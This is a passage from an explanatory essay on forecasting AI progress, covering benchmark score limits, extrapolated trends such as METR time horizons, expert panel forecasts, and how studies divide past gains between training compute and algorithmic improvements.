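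An upper limit on scores can be predictable even if individual models' scores aren't. Suppose 500 models with equal compute have scores that are normally distributed in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prediction for one new model will typically be off by about 0.5, even if the analyst knows the average exactly. But the analyst can estimate the 98% level from those 500 scores with a standard error of only about 0.06. If the next 500 models come from the same distribution, that level will stay the same.

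The maximum would be a worse target, because it tends to rise with the number of models tested even if the models don't get better. A single outlier can also determine it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but say that such results can come from overfitting to a test or from leaked questions.

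They describe the 98% level as performance that a competitive developer can reliably reach. That seems optimistic, since only one model in 50 scores above it. A developer who plans around the curve will probably fall short of it without unusually good post-training or many attempts.

The evidence is also weaker for proprietary frontier models. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to these models, attainable scores rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no visible gain on MATH Level 5 or on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition.

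### Extrapolated trends

Forecasts of the best score at a future date have to be made without the new model's test results and usually without knowing its training compute. A study from early 2025 compared six ways to make such forecasts for AI agents. Some predicted the benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, such as the leading component from Ruan and colleagues or a rating based on users' preferences, and then converted it into a benchmark score.

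The study forecast that by early 2026 the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with simple, unspecialised software would score 55%. In December 2025, the best score was about 81%, by Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly high, by about 0.3 log-odds.

A forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index did even better. Around the start of 2026, a forecaster noted that Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 154, and that the best score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Continuing that line from Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 gives about 166 for early September 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, released that month, a score of 167. A baseline of no change would have been off by 13 points, so the extrapolation's skill was above 0.9.

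Time horizons rose faster than extrapolation predicted. METR published its three doubling times on 29 January 2026, a week before Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The table shows each trend extended over the 73 days from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and how many doublings it fell short of Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Shortfall in doublings | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|
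| No change | 5.3 hours | 1.17 | 0 |
| Trend since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Trend since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Trend since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 0.35 | 0.70 |

All three trends were more accurate than the baseline, and the most recent one came closest. But one model isn't enough to tell which trend is best, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone is wider than the range of all four predictions, and only part of that error cancels when two models are compared. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted was less accurate than all three trends.

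The UK AI Security Institute also fitted a trend to the cyber tasks that AI models could complete, and later models exceeded it. Extrapolation can therefore overestimate or underestimate progress, and a trend that holds for a broad index may not hold for a particular skill.

### Expert judgment

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed,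 GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

The result came five years earlier than the median expert predicted, but a comment under the Institute's post points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one. GPT-5.2's score of 33% has a 95% interval of about 15% to 58%, so the forecast of 14% was just outside it. The forecast was also for the highest score any model would get. On a noisy test, the highest of many scores tends to overstate the winning model's ability, and a good forecast should allow for that.

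The panel was also divided, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting a score of at least 60% by 2030. A minority may turn out to be more accurate than the median, and the Institute plans to identify the most accurate panelists and examine their other predictions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel forecast a METR time horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of the year. The best measured value had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. These figures are consistent with the 80% horizon, since Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter.

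An increase from 3.1 to 3.4 hours is 0.13 doublings, which would take 12 to 26 days at METR's three rates. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, extrapolating from May to the end of December gives 7 hours at the slowest rate and about 20 at the fastest. The panel's forecast was much closer to no change than to any of these trends. Some panelists may have answered before METR published the May result, which would help explain why the forecast was so low.

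People who work closely with these measurements have made the same kind of mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee revisits predictions for 2026 made only a month earlier and calls those about software engineering much too conservative.

Judgment-based forecasts can also be too optimistic. AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. In December, the best score was still about 81%. The trend-based study's predicted date for reaching 85% was about half a year later than the scenario's, and closer to what happened.

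Some forecasts are hard to score. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a list of predictions partway through the year. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, after every model had failed on the hardest one in 2025. Several systems got perfect scores in July, so that prediction clearly came true. Another was that AI could write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. The forecaster called that outcome ambiguous, because AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with verified proofs or counterexamples, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided.

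Scoring forecasts early also makes forecasters look too cautious. A forecast of 14% for 2026 is proven too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast of 60% can't be proven too high until the year ends. An early tally will therefore contain many underestimates and hardly any overestimates. But early scoring can't explain every underestimate. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the older benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test).

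## What the fits can show about causes

Extrapolation works as long as the trend continues, but predicting what would happen if developers had less compute requires knowing what caused the trend. A close fit can't identify the cause, because compute, methods and data have all improved together.

### Attributions of past progress

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to divide the progress of image classifiers among compute, data and algorithms. In their 2022 model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves:

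$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\text{effective compute}) \times \sigma(\text{effective data})$$

Effective compute rises with the logarithm of training compute, plus a constant amount each year. Effective data rises in the same way with the number of training images. Both yearly amounts represent better algorithms.

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the gain to algorithms in most comparisons and roughly 30–55% to compute. Better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide partly because very different sets of constants fitted the data about equally well. They had to add prior assumptions about the constants to keep the estimates realistic.

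Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Hoffmann equation and let both of its penalties shrink every year:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which better methods reduce the two penalties. Their preferred version has no floor $E$, because the data couldn't determine it well.

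"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It attributes 60–95% of the gains to scaling, meaning larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms. The split depends on which two models are compared. Scaling accounts for 59% of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, and a more advanced recurrent network from 2016. It accounts for 95% of the gain between an early transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and GPT-2 a year later.

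Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, compared with about a million-fold growth in physical compute. No two models in the data directly show a gain that large. Neither study covers the recent growth of reinforcement learning, so their percentages don't carry over to the models of 2026.

### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Suppose that capability depends on compute and on better methods, and that both grow steadily at the frontier:

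$$\text{capability} = a + k \ln C + g t, \qquad \ln C = c + r t$$

Substituting the right-hand equation into the left-hand one gives

$$\text{capability} = \text{constant} + (k r + g)\,t$$

The frontier trend therefore determines only the sum $kr + g$. A large effect of compute with slow algorithmic progress fits exactly as well as a small effect with fast progress. Only models that depart from the compute trend can help separate the two, and those models usually differ in other ways too.

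*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by estimating $k$ within model families. Ho and colleagues assumed that all Llama models of one generation share a recipe, so the differences among them should reflect compute. They then counted the part of the frontier's rise that compute did not explain as algorithmic progress.

Their estimates of $k$ differ between generations, which changes the answer a lot. The table splits the frontier's rise of 0.55 capability units a year, on that paper's scale, assuming that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year.

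| Source of $k$ | $k$ | Due to compute | Left over | Leftover as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 23 |

This arithmetic nearly reproduces the published estimates of 4, 5 and 20. Compute's share of the rise is between 31% and 52%, depending on which Llama generation the slope comes from. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it.

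Economists have the same difficulty with the Solow residual, the growth that capital and labour don't account for. It includes measurement errors and the effects of every omitted input, as well as the technical progress it is often used to measure. Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance. Economists can at least take the weights for capital and labour from their shares of national income. $k$ has no comparable outside source, so an error in it directly biases the estimate of algorithmic progress.

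Better prediction doesn't solve the problem either. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equation. In some, the scaling exponents change over time, which means that new methods help large models more than small ones. Those versions had an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out models, compared with about 0.91 for the preferred version, which keeps the exponents fixed. The two kinds of equation imply very different gains from new methods for a small developer, but their accuracy is so similar that it gives little basis for choosing between them.

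### Why annual estimates differ

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they are uncertain and partly because they measure different things.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models that used compute most efficiently at each date from 2023 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead calculates how much of the growth in METR's time horizons remained after accounting for compute.

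| Source | Compute saving per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) | Pretraining compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× (1.9–37) | Training compute for a given time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1–50) | Most capable models at each date |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 9× (3–40) | Models with the best capability for their compute |
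| MIRI | 16–60× | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 |

Loss-based estimates cover only pretraining, while time horizons and benchmark scores also benefit from post-training. The estimate also depends on which models are followed. The most capable models show how quickly methods improved at the frontier, while the most efficient ones show how little compute a developer needs to match a level someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, switching from the most capable to the most efficient models raised the estimate from 6 to 9, with the same data and the same values of $k$.

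Ho and colleagues excluded models trained to imitate a larger one, because their recorded compute is misleadingly low. Including them would raise a catch-up estimate, as would better preparation for the benchmarks.

Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of 3-fold to 4-fold a year. One is the 2024 estimate from loss, another is a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and the third is based on falling prices for open models, corrected for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker support than it would be if all three had measured the same quantity.

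Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain labeled "algorithmic" may come from better data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The controlled experiment that crossed seven recipes with seven corpora also found a larger gain from data than from recipes.

### Gains that grow with compute

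Another way to study algorithmic progress is to retrain old models and measure the effect of each innovation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for the main changes in language-model training between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component with an older version and leave everything else alone. The base model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version, they adjusted the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

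| Change | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Newer optimizer (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05× |

If the savings multiplied, undoing four of the changes together would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse inside a modern model than it did in the model it was designed for, so ablations exaggerate its replacement's benefit. The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

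The full modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading recurrent network before transformers. Including generous estimates from the literature for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

They then tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters, subtracted a loss floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the rest:

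$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The exponents differ, so the transformer's advantage isn't a fixed factor. Setting the losses equal and solving for the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute $C$ gives an advantage of

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.067} C^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1}$$

The exponent of $C$ is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Replacing the transformer's newer components with older ones hardly changed the slope, and neither did changing the optimizer.

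Another innovation whose gain grows with the compute budget was the change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow about as fast as model size.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the following gains since 2012 for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The shares are fractions of the logarithm of the total gain.

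| Change | Compute factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older allocation | 352 | 72% |
| Newer allocation between size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain and about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. The 6.5-fold difference between the two gains could come from data selection, tokenizers, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

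The extrapolation spans a very wide range of compute. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1/60,000 of the 2023 budget. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, so the claim that they dominate is much safer than the figure of 3,360.

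The calculated factor of 3.7 for the newer allocation assumes that developers followed the older advice, which at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP leads to about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion training tokens. The calculation also uses the original Hoffmann constants, and the refitted ones give about 2.4. The 88% would stay the same, because the 352 is the measured gap between architectures divided by this factor, so a smaller gain from allocation means a larger one from architecture.

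These results also explain why estimates of algorithmic progress can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute every year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Estimated algorithmic progress is therefore rapid if the LSTM is the reference and zero if the ordinary transformer is, even though developers have invented nothing new.

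Small developers gain less from such methods than the average suggests. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) projected that models trained on a $1,000 budget would eventually come close to the best models, partly because better algorithms made every budget 2.8 times as effective each year. If most of that gain exists only at large scale, small models will catch up more slowly than projected.

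### Why the split has no unique answer

When a method's benefit grows with compute, even perfect measurements can't determine how much of the progress to attribute to the method and how much to compute. The table shows the loss above the floor that the two fitted curves give for a small and a large compute budget. The right-hand column is an extrapolation.

| Architecture | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
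|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer cuts this loss by a factor of 4.3. Compute accounts for 63% of the logarithm of that factor if it increases before the architecture changes, and 88% if it increases afterward. About a quarter of the improvement requires both changes and is credited to whichever comes second.

A Shapley decomposition would split that quarter equally and give compute 75%. This is a reasonable convention, but the four numbers give no reason to prefer it to 63% or 88%. The frontier decomposition by Mertens and colleagues avoids the problem only by assuming that compute has the same slope for every developer and period. In their results, the slope differed between smaller and larger models.

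The four numbers do show how much worse the large model would be with the old architecture, and how much worse the new architecture would be with the small budget. Both effects can be large at once, so they don't have to add up to 100%.

### What a causal claim requires

"Compute drives frontier progress" is a causal claim about what would happen if compute changed, and it is ambiguous until the change is specified. A developer could train one model with ten times the compute and the same recipe, or it could have ten times the compute for all its research over several years. Even in a single run, the extra compute could go toward more parameters, more data or both. Every size of Llama 3.1 trained on the same corpus, so the slope within that family describes the effect of adding parameters alone.

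The models compared also have to be alike in everything that affects capability, apart from compute and its consequences. Two sizes of model from the same family are fairly close to this, but models from different developers usually aren't, because whatever led one company to use more compute may also have improved its models in other ways.

Funding is an obvious common cause. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips in the largest training runs grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a log scale, more chips and longer runs account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in compute. Both depend largely on how much a developer decides to spend, and the same funding can also pay for talent and better data. A regression that omits talent and data quality will include some of their effect in its estimate for compute.

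The bias can also go the other way. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares an exponent for data of about 0.04, from observational estimates, with much larger exponents from experiments that hold algorithms fixed. If the experimental exponents are right, the regression underestimates the effect of scaling and, by a first-pass estimate, overstates the rate of algorithmic progress ninefold.

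The overstatement may be less than ninefold, because exponents depend on whether the equation includes a loss floor. The data exponent is 0.37 in the refitted Hoffmann equation, which has a floor, but 0.095 in the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, which doesn't. If the 0.04 comes from an equation without a floor, like the preferred one in the 2024 study, then 0.095 is the fairer comparison and the overstatement is a factor of about 2.4.

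Adding variables to the regression doesn't always help. Developers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute. A comment under the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if compute had stayed expensive, because researchers couldn't have afforded the trial and error. If so, better algorithms are partly a result of compute, and a regression that holds the quality of algorithms constant removes this part of compute's effect.

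Controlling for release period creates the same problem. The 7.5-fold shared gain in the study by Mertens and colleagues could include methods that developers discovered because they had more compute. Leaving out release periods would credit compute with everything else that improved over time. The regression can't separate these two kinds of progress, so it can't estimate the full effect of compute with or without release periods.

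### The case for compute

The best evidence that compute has a causal effect comes from the controlled training experiments, where differences in funding or talent can't explain why loss falls as compute grows. The result also doesn't depend on one architecture or optimizer, since loss fell steadily with compute in LSTMs, in old and new transformers, and with both optimizers tested.

Model families extend the evidence to much larger amounts of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues related time horizon to training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, over about four orders of magnitude and up to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and test. The slope explained 91% of the variance that the constants did not, and this rose to 95% when they adjusted compute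 for how well each model balanced size and data.

Compute probably affects capability at the frontier, since it has done so everywhere else. The four-way comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests that better methods alone couldn't have produced today's models, because transformers achieve little when trained with little compute.

One objection is that these results concern a fixed recipe, while frontier developers change the recipe with every generation. The time horizons in the family comparison also come mostly from benchmark scores rather than direct tests, and the gains flatten somewhat for the largest models. Pretraining compute isn't the only route to progress, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many tasks.

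The experiments therefore strongly support the claim that more compute improves a model built with a given recipe. They give less direct support to the claim that compute was necessary for most of the past rise, because that claim depends on extrapolating old methods to compute budgets nobody has used them with. They can't support the claim that compute caused a particular percentage of the rise, because the percentage also depends on a convention.

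### A forecast for slower compute growth

Forecasts for policy need a causal model, since a policy changes the conditions behind the trend. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to METR's time horizons if the growth of compute slowed. In their model, the growth rate of the time horizon is

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute and $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The constant $\gamma$ describes how strongly time horizon responds to compute with a fixed recipe, and they estimate it at 0.454 from the two model families.

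They then assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Over time, this gives

$$g_A = \phi\, g_E$$

where $g_E$ is the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate $g$, the equations combine into $g_Y = \gamma(1 + \phi)\,g$. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of time horizons.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the progress towards it falls in the period of slow growth.

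This result depends largely on the assumption about algorithms. With a doubling time of seven months, $g_Y$ is 1.19 a year, so $g_C + g_A$ is 1.19 / 0.454, or 2.62. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $g_A$ at 1.27, which leaves 1.35 for compute. If algorithms kept improving at this rate, halving the growth of compute would lower the sum from 2.62 to 1.94. Time horizons would then grow 26% more slowly, instead of 50%.

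The family comparison tests only the effect of compute when the recipe is fixed. It can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow down if developers had to shrink their experiments, because none of its models came from a developer in that position. The historical trend can't show this either, because OpenAI's compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one alternative, in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. When they gave researchers two-thirds of the weight, halving compute growth slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%. This check still assumes that research needs a growing supply of compute. The model also excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more compute.

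Two policies that both "slow compute" could have different effects, so a forecast for one shouldn't be used to judge the other. A limit on all AI compute would slow both training runs and experiments, so the 50% figure would apply if the model is right. A limit on the largest training runs would leave developers free to experiment as before. In the same model, halving the growth of training compute alone gives the 26% figure.

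The dates also depend on METR's long-run doubling time. On the faster trend since 2023, AI would start completing month-long tasks at 50% reliability in September 2027. That is before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so most of the delay would disappear. Faster progress in 2026 doesn't contradict the causal model, though, because the slowdown in its scenario hasn't started.

### Evidence that could identify the effect

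The most direct experiment would train old and new recipes on old and new data at several widely spaced compute budgets. The experiment that crossed recipes with corpora ran its full grid at only one budget. Training just the oldest and newest recipes, each on the oldest and newest corpora, at, say, 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP would show whether the benefits of new recipes and data grow with scale. These measurements would replace much of the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. Each combination would need careful tuning at each budget, since a badly tuned old recipe would make progress look faster than it was.

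Such a grid couldn't show whether less compute leads to fewer discoveries. A large developer could study that by giving comparable research teams randomly chosen compute budgets for a year, then testing the methods they found in identical training runs. Random assignment would keep the developer from giving the best teams the most chips. The experiment would estimate $\phi$ for small and medium-sized projects, though perhaps not for discoveries that take many years or emerge only at frontier scale.

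Accidental changes in compute supply are the closest thing to an experiment at the frontier itself. A fire at a data centre, a late chip delivery or a new export restriction could reduce one developer's compute without immediately changing its staff or data. Researchers could compare its progress before and after with that of unaffected developers:

$$\text{effect per unit of } \ln C = \frac{\text{change in capability, affected minus unaffected}}{\text{change in } \ln C \text{, affected minus unaffected}}$$

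This works only if the shock affects capability through compute alone. Export restrictions might not meet that condition, because a developer that expects a long shortage has a reason to work harder on efficient methods. Unaffected developers may also publish discoveries that the affected one can use, which would hide some of the shortage's effect.

The effect of a single shock would probably be too small to measure. With the average $k$ of 0.168 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, halving a developer's training compute lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. That is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year. The ten best models in the same data were spread over about 0.2 units, so ordinary differences among developers could easily hide the effect. A convincing estimate would need many such shocks or a much larger one, along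 with compute records that developers rarely publish.
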